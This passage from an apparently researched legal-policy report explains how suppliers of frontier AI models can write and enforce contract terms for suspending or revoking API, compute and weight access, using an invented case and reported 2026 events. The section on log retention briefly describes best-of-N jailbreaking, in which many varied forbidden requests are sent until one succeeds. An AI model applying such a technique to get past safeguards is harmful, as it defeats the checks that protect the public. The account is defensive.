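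Access has since become more routine. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, for which security teams can apply (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). An organisation's tier determines which security tasks it may use the later Mythos 5.2 for. By December, public-sector teams that met additional criteria could also use that model on Amazon's cloud for the US government (unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026)).

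Checking users before admitting them does not show who is actually using the model. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. According to the report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information leaked in an earlier breach. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. If the report is right, the weak point was on the supplier's side, which would matter to a recipient accused of a leak.

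OpenAI publishes more detailed terms for Daybreak. The Blue tier relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. The Red tier adds models built for cybersecurity and needs separate approval, which only organisations can currently apply for. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check on the business by Persona, an identity company, followed by OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also requires applicants to be willing to answer further questions after they get access. This requirement is a modest audit right that takes almost no effort to include.

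Several of Daybreak's terms are easy to check because OpenAI's own systems record whether the customer has complied. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key, a small device that can stand in for a password, or lose their access. Organisations in the Red tier must enforce single sign-on, which routes every login through the employer's own system. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, only from network addresses the customer has registered. If Northmere had a similar rule, its servers would have prevented the breach by rejecting a subcontractor who used Calder's key from another network.

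Some breaches of OpenAI's ban on cyber abuse are easier to prove than others. A missing document can prove that security work was done "without proper authorization", but proving "malicious intent" usually takes much more evidence.

Daybreak also bars resale and any use for outside customers, including security services that a member sells. The case of Data Ingenious, an Indian software company, shows why a ban on onward transfer needs this much detail. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as writing that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers". He may have meant that the company checks its own products with the model to make them safer for customers, or that customers can have their own systems scanned. Nobody has alleged a breach, and the company says its plans are subject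 to the access conditions. A clause that specifies who may send requests and whose code they may submit would distinguish between these two uses, which would be hard to do under a ban on "sharing access".

### Who holds the logs

Anthropic initially required customers of its most powerful models to let it, or the cloud company hosting the model, keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The requirement took effect on 9 June 2026 and applied even to customers who had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited cases, such as when an automated system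 flags something. A log they can't alter records each time they look.

Retention periods set a deadline for the supplier to preserve evidence. Suppose Northmere also deletes its logs after 30 days. When Calder reports the breach on Friday, the subcontractor has had access for 18 days, so Northmere has 12 days before the first records of that access are deleted. Its contract should let it halt deletion by its own staff or the cloud company as soon as it suspects a breach.

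Customers disliked the data retention requirement, as Anthropic had expected. It had warned that the rule could pose "real risks to our business success" (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that many regulated firms could not use the models under the requirement and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. The need to keep data confidential also limits how recipients use the access they have. An official told The Indian Express (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*) that India's computer emergency response team kept its Mythos trials small to avoid exposing sensitive government data on third-party servers.

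In September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the customer stores the data in its own cloud account and Anthropic's systems still monitor it for misuse. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promises eligible customers zero data retention on two general models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until the system is ready. Eight members of a financial-sector security group, which includes the security chiefs of several large American banks, helped define the requirements. Any logging clause should answer their four questions, as listed in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a human may look at the data.

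OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, reveals less to the supplier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that examine related requests together and send the company only the type and severity of any alert. The customer keeps the content and can choose to share it in an appeal.

Both designs protect customers' secrets and still let the supplier detect some misuse, but they make a breach harder to prove. An alert marked "severe" may justify a temporary suspension, but it would not persuade an arbitrator that Calder attacked a hospital if Calder holds the only record and refuses to produce it. A supplier that accepts such a system should require the recipient to keep the records for a minimum period, protect them against alteration and produce the relevant ones within a few days of an alert. The contract can add that if records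 are missing without a good explanation, whoever decides the dispute may assume the records would have shown a breach.

### Who decides that a breach has occurred

The simplest clause lets the supplier alone decide whether the customer has breached the condition, often with words such as "in its sole opinion". This allows a fast response, which matters if someone is using the model for an attack, but the clause is also the easiest to abuse. If Northmere started selling engineering software in competition with Calder, it could use a doubtful log entry in the week of Calder's biggest product launch as a pretext to cut Calder off. Even an honest supplier may misread a security test as an attack.

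English courts put some limit on such powers. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer had disappeared at sea, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act. The company concluded that he had killed himself. The Supreme Court held that the company had lacked good enough evidence for that conclusion, and the widow won. American courts generally imply a duty of good faith into contracts, though its strength varies by state. Calder would have to sue to benefit from either protection, and the launch would be long past by the time the case ended.

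A clause that requires the supplier to act reasonably gives the recipient more room to challenge the supplier's decision. An honest supplier may then hesitate to act, because it may owe damages if a court later disagrees. The drafter can reduce this risk by listing what counts as reasonable grounds, such as use of a key from an unregistered address or the discovery of a copy with the recipient's mark. If the parties compete, the contract should also leave the decision to safety staff who have no sales role, and bar the supplier's product teams from seeing the recipient's logs.

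An independent assessor can settle technical facts within days and can inspect Calder's secrets without showing them to Northmere. Independence depends on who appoints the assessor and who controls the findings. Northmere and Calder could borrow some terms from Anthropic's arrangement with METR, although METR assesses Anthropic, not its customers. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. However, Anthropic chose METR, and outside experts worry about developers choosing their own reviewers. Northmere and Calder could avoid this problem by agreeing on a list of assessors when they sign, or by letting a neutral body appoint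 one.

An arbitrator hears both sides and can interpret the contract as well as find facts. The main drawback is that a full arbitration often takes many months, during which a recipient in breach may keep using the model or an innocent one may stay cut off. Arbitrators may also know little about AI and need an expert's help.

These roles can be divided. Northmere, acting reasonably, could decide whether to suspend access for a few days. An assessor could then establish the facts, and an arbitrator could decide whatever the parties still dispute. In the invented case, an assessor could probably establish in an afternoon that the subcontractor's machine was not on Schedule 1. Whether Calder counts as knowing what a manager kept secret is a question about the meaning of the contract, so it should go to the arbitrator.

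## Reserving the right to suspend and revoke

Unless the contract provides otherwise, English and American law generally let Northmere end it only if Calder's breach is serious enough to defeat much of the contract's purpose. Leaking the weights would probably qualify, but sending a monthly list late would not. If Northmere closes Calder's account over a breach that a court later finds too minor, Northmere is itself in breach and may owe damages. The contract therefore has to spell out when Northmere may suspend access and when it may revoke the licence.

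### The clauses in order of use

Every later step depends on notice, so the contract should name the people who receive it and state when it takes effect. Otherwise Calder can claim that a warning went to an unread mailbox and that its time to fix the breach never began. Northmere should write to two people at Calder, one of them a director or lawyer, because its usual contact may be the manager who caused the breach. The notice should identify the broken condition, the evidence and the correction Northmere wants.

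Some breaches can't wait for an exchange of letters. If Northmere's only remedy is to terminate after 30 days' notice, a thief with Calder's access key has a month to use it. Northmere's lawyers might write:

> Northmere may suspend the affected access without prior notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone not named in Schedule 1 is using the model, that a copy of the weights is on an unlisted machine, or that continued access creates a serious risk of injury or of damage to other people's computer systems. Northmere shall give its reasons within four hours. The suspension ends after seven days unless the assessor confirms the grounds.

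Without the seven-day limit, Northmere could extend the suspension indefinitely and so end the contract without proving anything. For the hosted deployment, it also needs a matching promise from the cloud company to act on Northmere's instructions.

A suspension can put the supplier in breach of its own service commitments. The buyer-side template terms in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, suggest a credit of half the month's fees if the service is available for less than 99% of the month, a threshold that allows about seven hours of interruption. The only exceptions are for maintenance, and a safety suspension would be hard to describe that way. A supplier that accepts such terms should add an exception for safety suspensions.

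The contract should also specify whether the customer pays while access is suspended. The main AI vendors' standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the vendor's control, which excuses the vendor from providing the service but usually leaves the customer paying, according to Queen Mary University of London research summarised in Solicitors Journal (2026). Such terms cover events like Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, which followed a US government directive. For a suspected breach, it would be fairer to stop the fees during the suspension and charge them only if the assessor confirms the breach.

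A cure period is the time a recipient has to fix a breach before the supplier may end the contract. Without one, Calder could lose a model its business depends on over an honest mistake, which gives it a strong reason to hide mistakes. But a cure period for every breach would let Calder share a key, cancel it when Northmere complains and share another next month. Some breaches also can't be fixed, such as the release of weights on the internet. Northmere could allow ten working days for most breaches, but none for giving the weights to an outsider, knowingly filing a false report, or breaking the same condition twice in a year. It might make an exception for an accidental leak that Calder reports on time, since Calder would otherwise have the most reason to hide the worst incidents.

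A right to restrict part of a buyer's access lets the supplier respond to moderate breaches. A supplier that can only cut off all access will often do nothing, because total withdrawal seems disproportionate. Northmere might cancel one team's keys, lower the volume cap, block security work or move Calder to a less capable model. Buyers' terms can obstruct these partial restrictions too. Bridge and colleagues would require 30 days' notice before the supplier reduces capacity, and would let the customer leave without penalty if the model refuses too many permitted requests for two measurement periods in a row. Solicitors Journal suggests that customers ask for lower fees if the service falls back to a weaker model, which is a reasonable concession for keeping some access in place. Once Northmere has transferred a full copy of the weights, it can restrict only support and future versions.

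Drafters of termination clauses need to avoid disputes about how serious a breach was. In English contract law, a "condition" can mean a term whose breach always justifies termination, which differs from its meaning in copyright. But calling a term a "condition" may not be enough. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1973), a sales company had promised, as a "condition", to visit six car makers every week. The House of Lords refused to accept that one missed visit out of roughly 1,500 could end the contract. It is safer to write that Northmere may terminate for any breach of listed clauses, however minor, and to keep the list short.

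A ban on onward transfer usually does not cover the sale of the recipient itself. If a hostile company buys Calder's shares, Calder still holds the licence and has transferred nothing. A change-of-control clause would require notice before the sale and give Northmere, say, 30 days to object. Such sales have mattered to suppliers in practice, as when OpenAI decided to end access for Cursor, a maker of coding software, after SpaceX bought it. The clause should define control as either owning most of the shares or having the power to appoint most of the directors, because an investor can run a company with less than half of its shares. To prevent abuse, Northmere should be able to object only if the new owner would have failed Northmere's original checks.

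Northmere may also want to leave without alleging any breach. If it can't, it must keep supplying a recipient it no longer trusts until the term ends or it finds proof of a breach. The recipient's main protection is a long notice period. In May 2026, xAI gave developers less than two weeks' notice that it was retiring several models. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes one developer who had just spent time and money moving to one of those models and vowed never to depend on xAI again.

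Some duties have to continue after the contract ends, or Northmere will lose its right to inspect Calder's machines when it most needs to check whether Calder has deleted the weights. Bridge and colleagues drafted a deletion clause to protect customers' data, but its method also works for weights. The clause lists derived material that a party might otherwise keep, such as logs and cached answers, limits storage in backups to 90 days and forbids anyone to restore the data during that time. For Calder, the list would include modified versions of the model. Since deletion can also destroy evidence, Calder should first give the assessor a sealed copy of its access records.

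If Northmere lets Calder share the model with a subsidiary or contractor, Calder must pass the conditions on, which is known as flow-down. Otherwise, the sub-licensee may have no safety duties and may keep its rights after Calder loses its own. In *VLM Holdings v Ravensworth* (2013), an English court held that a sub-licence can survive the end of the licence it came from. Northmere's contract should therefore state that every sub-licence ends when Calder's licence does, and every sub-licence should repeat this term and let Northmere enforce it directly.

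### What published terms provide

Standard API terms give suppliers most of these rights. According to Solicitors Journal, many vendors can terminate without cause and suspend the service where the law requires it. Some can also change, during the contract, the list of countries they serve. Licences for downloadable weights focus on ending the user's permission, because the supplier has no service to suspend.

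| Terms | Immediate suspension | Termination for breach | Termination without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's business terms (2023) | If the law requires it, for a credible risk of harm, or for material or repeated policy violations | After 30 days if the customer has not cured a material breach | If the law or a credible risk of harm requires it |
| Anthropic's commercial terms (2025) | For a risk to the service, a prohibited use or a legal bar | After 30 days if the customer has not cured a material breach | On 30 days' notice |
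| Meta's Llama 3 licence (2024) | No separate right | No cure period; the user must delete the model | No general right |
| Google's Gemma terms (2024) | Google may restrict use "remotely or otherwise" | No cure period; the user must delete all copies, including modified ones | No general right |

OpenAI's wording is more useful for safety because it covers a credible risk to third parties even if the customer has broken no rule. Anthropic's 30-day exit is quick for a supplier, but in that time a customer could struggle to replace a model it has built into its products. The two weight licences are stricter on paper because they offer no cure period, but neither developer can see whether a user has deleted anything. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely" but has no obvious way to enforce this against a copy on someone's own computer.

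### A right to leave without cause: SpaceX and Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Anthropic badly needed the capacity because its revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. It had planned for tenfold growth. SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public, had spare capacity because its own model, Grok, had too few users to fill the machines.

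Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil" in February. He now wrote on X that he had met its senior staff and been impressed. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that this right was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and saw the deal as a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

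Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the commercial terms in an investor filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title.

Musk soon described the deal differently, writing that it was a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. According to The Standard, he explained that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computing power back if supplies became very tight, but would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The filing had not mentioned a six-month lease. The difference matters a great deal to investors, because six months' rent is at most $7.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk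 walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

The following week SpaceX amended its filing to state that either party could give the 90 days' notice only after the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have meant the shortest time the lease could last. Taken literally, his words implied about 270 days, and the original filing implied 90.

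The deal has since grown. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a share sale that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms extending into 2029. The rent was due to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that neither side can cancel during the agreements' initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side may leave on 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the agreements could therefore end around the end of April and the end of June 2027 at the earliest.

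In November an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts claimed that the deal would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. At a conference on 18 November he said that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and that it wanted much more capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Infobae reported on 17 November that neither side was known to have given notice of cancellation.

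The right to terminate on notice makes the right Musk claimed largely unnecessary. If he concluded in February 2027 that Claude was harming humanity, SpaceX could give notice to terminate the agreement whose initial period ended in January. It could act on a suspicion it couldn't prove, because it wouldn't have to state a reason and no arbitrator would have to decide what harming humanity means.

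The 90-day exit right is still a poor safety measure. A model helping with an attack can do its damage long before the 90 days are up. Anthropic would keep the machines throughout the notice period, at a cost of about $9 billion at the full rate, and could use the time to move its work elsewhere. According to Infobae, its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled except for a serious breach that is not fixed. SpaceX's exit right also gives Anthropic no incentive to be careful, because SpaceX may leave just to use the processors for Grok. Since the right is mutual, Anthropic could also leave if it disliked a safety demand from SpaceX.

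SpaceX also has a strong financial reason not to leave. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that those rentals now bring in more than half of its revenue. A supplier this dependent on a customer will hesitate to drop it over a safety concern, but it can threaten to leave during an argument about price. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, thought the wording of Musk's claimed right mattered less than "who's running the provision". Northmere would do better with a narrow right to suspend immediately for danger and a separate, general right to leave on long notice.

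### Open licences that the supplier can change

Suppliers who publish their weights for anyone to download usually have no right to suspend or revoke access. In April 2024 Microsoft released WizardLM 2 under Apache, a common open-source licence, and then deleted the model because it had not undergone toxicity testing. Other people had already downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft could not retract the licence. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) cite the case in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, which argues for open licences that a developer can change after release.

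Their "modifiable" licence would add a clause to an existing one and the letter M to its name, as in M-MIT. The developer could then require all users to move to a newer version, accept a new restriction on use or stop using the model altogether. Four limits are meant to prevent abuse:

- **Uniform use.** A change must apply to all users in the same situation, so the developer can't single out a critic or a competitor.
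- **Good faith.** The developer needs demonstrable grounds to correct a flaw in the model, avoid liability or prevent harm to society. It may not use the clause to start charging fees.
- **Flow-down.** Anyone who has passed the model on must pass on the change as well.
- **Time to comply.** Users get a period that reflects both the danger and the difficulty of the change.

Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyses body movements to prevent accidents at work. If its developer learned that people were using it for mass surveillance by recognising individuals from the way they walk, it could ban that use for everyone and give users 30 days to comply. The ban has to be clear enough that users can apply it themselves. Gagnon and colleagues reject a ban on "evil purposes" as too subjective.

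The obvious objection is that nobody can safely build on a model whose licence may be withdrawn. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, holds that this freedom must be permanent as long as the user does nothing wrong, so by its definition software under a modifiable licence is not free. Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users would stay away, but reply that businesses increasingly design products to work with several models, and that some developers might publish models they would otherwise keep private.

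The reply works for a company that uses a model with little modification. It is less convincing for Calder's research group, which may spend months modifying and testing a model and would have to repeat most of that work with a replacement. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge this burden and would allow more time for difficult changes. A promise not to revoke for two years except for a listed danger would reassure such users more, but it would also limit the developer's response to unforeseen dangers.

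Enforcement is harder. Gagnon and colleagues admit that the systems people use to share models contain no "kill switch" and that copies send no information back to their source. They suggest that users register for email notices or that hosting platforms send automatic alerts. Both would reach people willing to comply, but someone running a surveillance system could ignore the message. If weights have no copyright, the developer may also have no enforceable right against someone who obtained them from a third party. A modifiable licence is therefore best at getting careful users to replace a faulty model, and it may help the developer show that it acted responsibly. It does little against a deliberate wrongdoer, and the rule on uniform use prevents the developer from singling that person out. To act against one offender, the developer still needs an ordinary right to terminate for breach.

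### California's 96-hour duty

Revocation is a legal duty for some developers. The California AI Transparency Act covers publicly accessible systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. It requires their providers to build hidden labels into what the systems produce. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the Act's start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

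The provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the labels. In the text that Henderson and Lemley quote, the licensee must stop using the system after the revocation. The Act does not require the provider to wait for the licensee to fix the breach. It also does not require the provider to monitor its licensees, so a provider that doesn't check may never make the discovery that starts the 96 hours.

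The deadline conflicts with many ordinary licences. A 30-day cure period ends long after it, as would the 30 days in Gagnon and colleagues' example. A provider that has granted an irrevocable licence could have to break either the law or its contract. It should add an exception that allows immediate revocation wherever a statute requires it.

Unlike a private licence, the Act places a statutory duty to stop directly on the licensee, and public lawyers such as the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. They can also seek $5,000 a day from a provider that fails to comply. The Act doesn't remove a copy from the licensee's computer, but a licensee that continues to use it is now breaking the law as well as disobeying the developer.

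### How a supplier can lose the right

The word "irrevocable" can defeat an otherwise careful termination clause. Recipients ask for it because they, or their investors, fear losing a model they depend on. Gagnon and colleagues argue that even open-source licences must be revocable if the user breaks their terms. But in *Nano-Proprietary v. Canon* (2008), an American appeals court held that even a material breach did not allow a patent owner to terminate Canon's licence for display technology, because the parties had agreed that the licence was irrevocable. The owner had tried to end it after a dispute over Canon's joint venture with Toshiba. If Calder insists on the word, Northmere should write "irrevocable except under the clauses on suspension and termination".

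A supplier can also lose its right by failing to act. If it knows of a breach and carries on as normal, a court may infer that it has waived the right, or given it up. Contracts often include a "no waiver" clause to prevent this, but the clause does not always work. In *Tele2 v Post Office* (2009), a phone-card company had failed to provide guarantees from its parent company, and the Post Office continued with the contract for almost a year before trying to terminate. The English Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had chosen to keep the contract in force, despite the no-waiver clause.

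Northmere therefore shouldn't keep sending invoices for months after Calder's report without addressing it. It should write promptly that it is investigating, that it reserves its right to terminate and that any continued access is temporary. It should then decide by a stated date, because a reservation of rights may not protect it indefinitely. Northmere should also enforce its terms consistently across customers. If it has ignored late reports from ten other companies, Calder will argue that strict enforcement in its case is a pretext.

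Insolvency is the hardest risk to address in a contract. A failing company may dismiss its security staff or try to sell whatever it holds, so a supplier wants the contract to end as soon as the recipient becomes insolvent. OpenAI's 2023 terms allowed either side to terminate if the other entered insolvency proceedings. But Section 365(e) of the US Bankruptcy Code makes most such clauses unenforceable once a bankruptcy case begins. The automatic stay, a freeze on action against the bankrupt company, generally also prevents the supplier from terminating on other grounds without the court's permission.

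Under section 365, the bankrupt company or its trustee (the person who takes charge of its affairs) can choose whether to keep a contract that both sides still have to perform. To keep it, the company must cure past breaches or promptly arrange to do so, and must also give adequate assurance that it will comply in future. Section 365(c) lets a supplier veto this if other law would excuse the supplier from accepting a substitute for the original recipient, as is usual for non-exclusive patent and copyright licences.

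Appeals courts disagree about whether the veto applies when the bankrupt company wants to keep a licence rather than sell it. The doubts about copyright in weights add to the uncertainty. Northmere can improve its position by stating in the contract that it chose Calder for its security and that nobody else may take over the licence. If Calder's named security staff leave, Northmere should urgently ask the court for permission to suspend, citing the danger to the weights, not Calder's finances.

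English law is stricter on delay. Since 2020, suppliers of goods or services have generally been barred from terminating a contract because the customer has entered an insolvency procedure. During the procedure, they also can't terminate for an earlier breach they hadn't yet acted on, unless the insolvency officeholder or the company agrees or a court gives permission. A supplier that spends months deciding how to respond to a leak could therefore be unable to terminate over it if the customer enters an insolvency procedure in the meantime.

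If Northmere goes bankrupt, its trustee may reject the licence, which means refusing to perform it any further. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would then let Calder keep its existing rights for the rest of the term, provided that it continues to pay royalties. The section covers only licences of intellectual property, but the Code's definition includes trade secrets, so a licence of secret weights probably qualifies even if copyright doesn't protect them. Calder can't compel the bankrupt company to provide updates, support or monitoring, however, and it could lawfully go on using the model even if nobody were left at Northmere to receive its incident reports.

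Section 365(n) is much less useful for API access, because Calder has no copy of the model and the trustee can stop running the servers. For transferred weights, Northmere can prepare by naming an independent body in the original contract to receive reports and order suspensions if Northmere stops doing so. Calder should promise its cooperation directly to that body in a separate agreement, so that the promise does not depend on what Northmere's trustee does with the licence.

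## Withdrawing API access, compute and weights

Even if the contract allows Northmere to suspend or revoke Calder's access, someone still has to cancel the keys, stop the machines or delete the files. Closing an API account takes minutes, but ending a compute lease can take months if the recipient is entitled to a transition period. Weights on Calder's own machines are the hardest to withdraw because only Calder can delete them. Northmere needs Calder's cooperation, a technical control it built in before delivery, or a court order.

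### Closing an API account

Northmere can disable Calder's account on its own servers, so that every request returns an error. Cancelling only the key that the manager shared would disrupt Calder less, but anyone with administrator rights may have created other keys. Northmere should therefore check every key and login session on the account. It should also cancel queued jobs, which may otherwise run for hours. If Calder has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own examples) on Northmere's servers, Northmere can switch off that version too.

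Suppliers also cut off access when they retire an old model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI would stop accepting API requests for GPT-5 on that date, and that customers' fine-tuned versions would stop working too. OpenAI had given its usual six months' notice, which is a fair guide to how long customers may need to move a product to another model, but a customer that loses access over a suspected breach does not get that time.

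Google will handle some retirements by sending requests for the old model to a newer one, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps working, but the answers and prices change. A supplier that withdraws a model for safety reasons should turn off this rerouting, or the customer may get a more capable model than the one it lost.

Access through cloud platforms and resellers has to be cut off separately. TecAdmin notes that Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they host, so a model can stay available there after Anthropic withdraws it from its own API. When a cloud company hosts the model, that company has to shut it down and cancel the logins. A reseller may know Calder only under a subsidiary's name.

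Calder's staff may also use the model through another company's software, which sends every customer's requests under that company's key. Northmere probably can't tell which of those requests come from Calder, and cutting off the software company would remove access for all its customers. Northmere's contracts with such companies should require them to block a named customer and its affiliates within, say, 24 hours.

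A customer that loses its account can come back under another name. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If so, each account produced about 670 exchanges on average, and losing any one of them would have had little effect.

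According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, a later Anthropic report alleges that the practice continued after the accusation, and attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so Anthropic can't stop it by closing one. Anthropic is making these accusations against competitors, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

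Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told CNBC that the problem was very hard to stop completely but that slowing it was worth the effort. Anthropic's later *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut from 23 million exchanges would still leave 2.3 million. These percentages are the company's own estimate and presumably leave out any copying it has failed to detect.

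Closing accounts therefore works much better against Calder, which has a name and a business to protect, than against someone prepared to lie about who they are. A letter clearly withdrawing permission helps in both cases. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the main American hacking statute by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. Northmere's letter should state that Calder no longer has permission to use Northmere's servers through any account, including someone else's.

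### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

OpenAI is one of the few suppliers that have publicly announced that they would withdraw a large customer's access, in this case Cursor's, and then had to decide whether to do it. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date.

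OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, writing in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It claimed that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought the company, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

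The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice allowed. The proposed date fell exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests a 90-day window, though OpenAI did not state the window's length. Cursor would immediately stop receiving new models. This kept OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, from an owner OpenAI distrusted, without taking existing models from developers who relied on them.

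After the cut-off, developers could still have connected their own OpenAI keys to Cursor for chat and some agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), though not for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). OpenAI would then have had a direct contract with each of those developers and an account it could close. However, its answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned, so SpaceX might still have been able to collect them.

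OpenAI also had limited commercial leverage. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at about 5%. Tom's Guide describes this as a share of model traffic, while Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) describes it as a share of customers. Anthropic said it would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

On 12 November OpenAI extended access instead of ending it and set no new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. The tool, now called Grok Build, received the whole GPT-6 family,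 including Astra.

The companies have not described the new protections, so outsiders can't tell whether they address OpenAI's original concern. The financial terms are also undisclosed, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses about commercial motives, including that OpenAI wants more revenue before going public.

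The notice gave the two companies about three months to negotiate, and OpenAI obtained new terms without cutting anyone off. A supplier whose right to cancel expires on a fixed date may lose that right if it simply continues the service past the date while negotiating. It should get the recipient to sign an extension that preserves the right.

### Ending a compute lease

A data-centre owner can suspend a recipient's account, cut its network connection or switch off the processors. Each of these takes minutes, and the owner does not need to know what the recipient is running.

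If a large training run is stopped, the recipient loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. The run saves these checkpoints regularly, and each contains the unfinished model and the information needed to resume training. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, 419 of them unplanned, and still made productive use of more than 90% of the time.

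The idle machines are the larger cost. A seven-day suspension of the whole site would waste about $290 million of computing time at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. A lease should therefore state who pays if the owner's suspicion is wrong, and let the owner suspend only part of the capacity. The owner could, for example, stop training but leave running the machines that answer existing users' requests. Those users may include hospitals or other businesses that had nothing to do with the breach.

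A checkpoint may already be a capable model, and a recipient that copies it elsewhere can continue training there. An owner that suspects dangerous training should therefore block outgoing transfers first, then stop the run, and only then notify the recipient. The owner will then hold a valuable file that the recipient regards as its own. One solution is to keep the checkpoint encrypted in the data centre and give the key to an independent assessor until the parties resolve the dispute.

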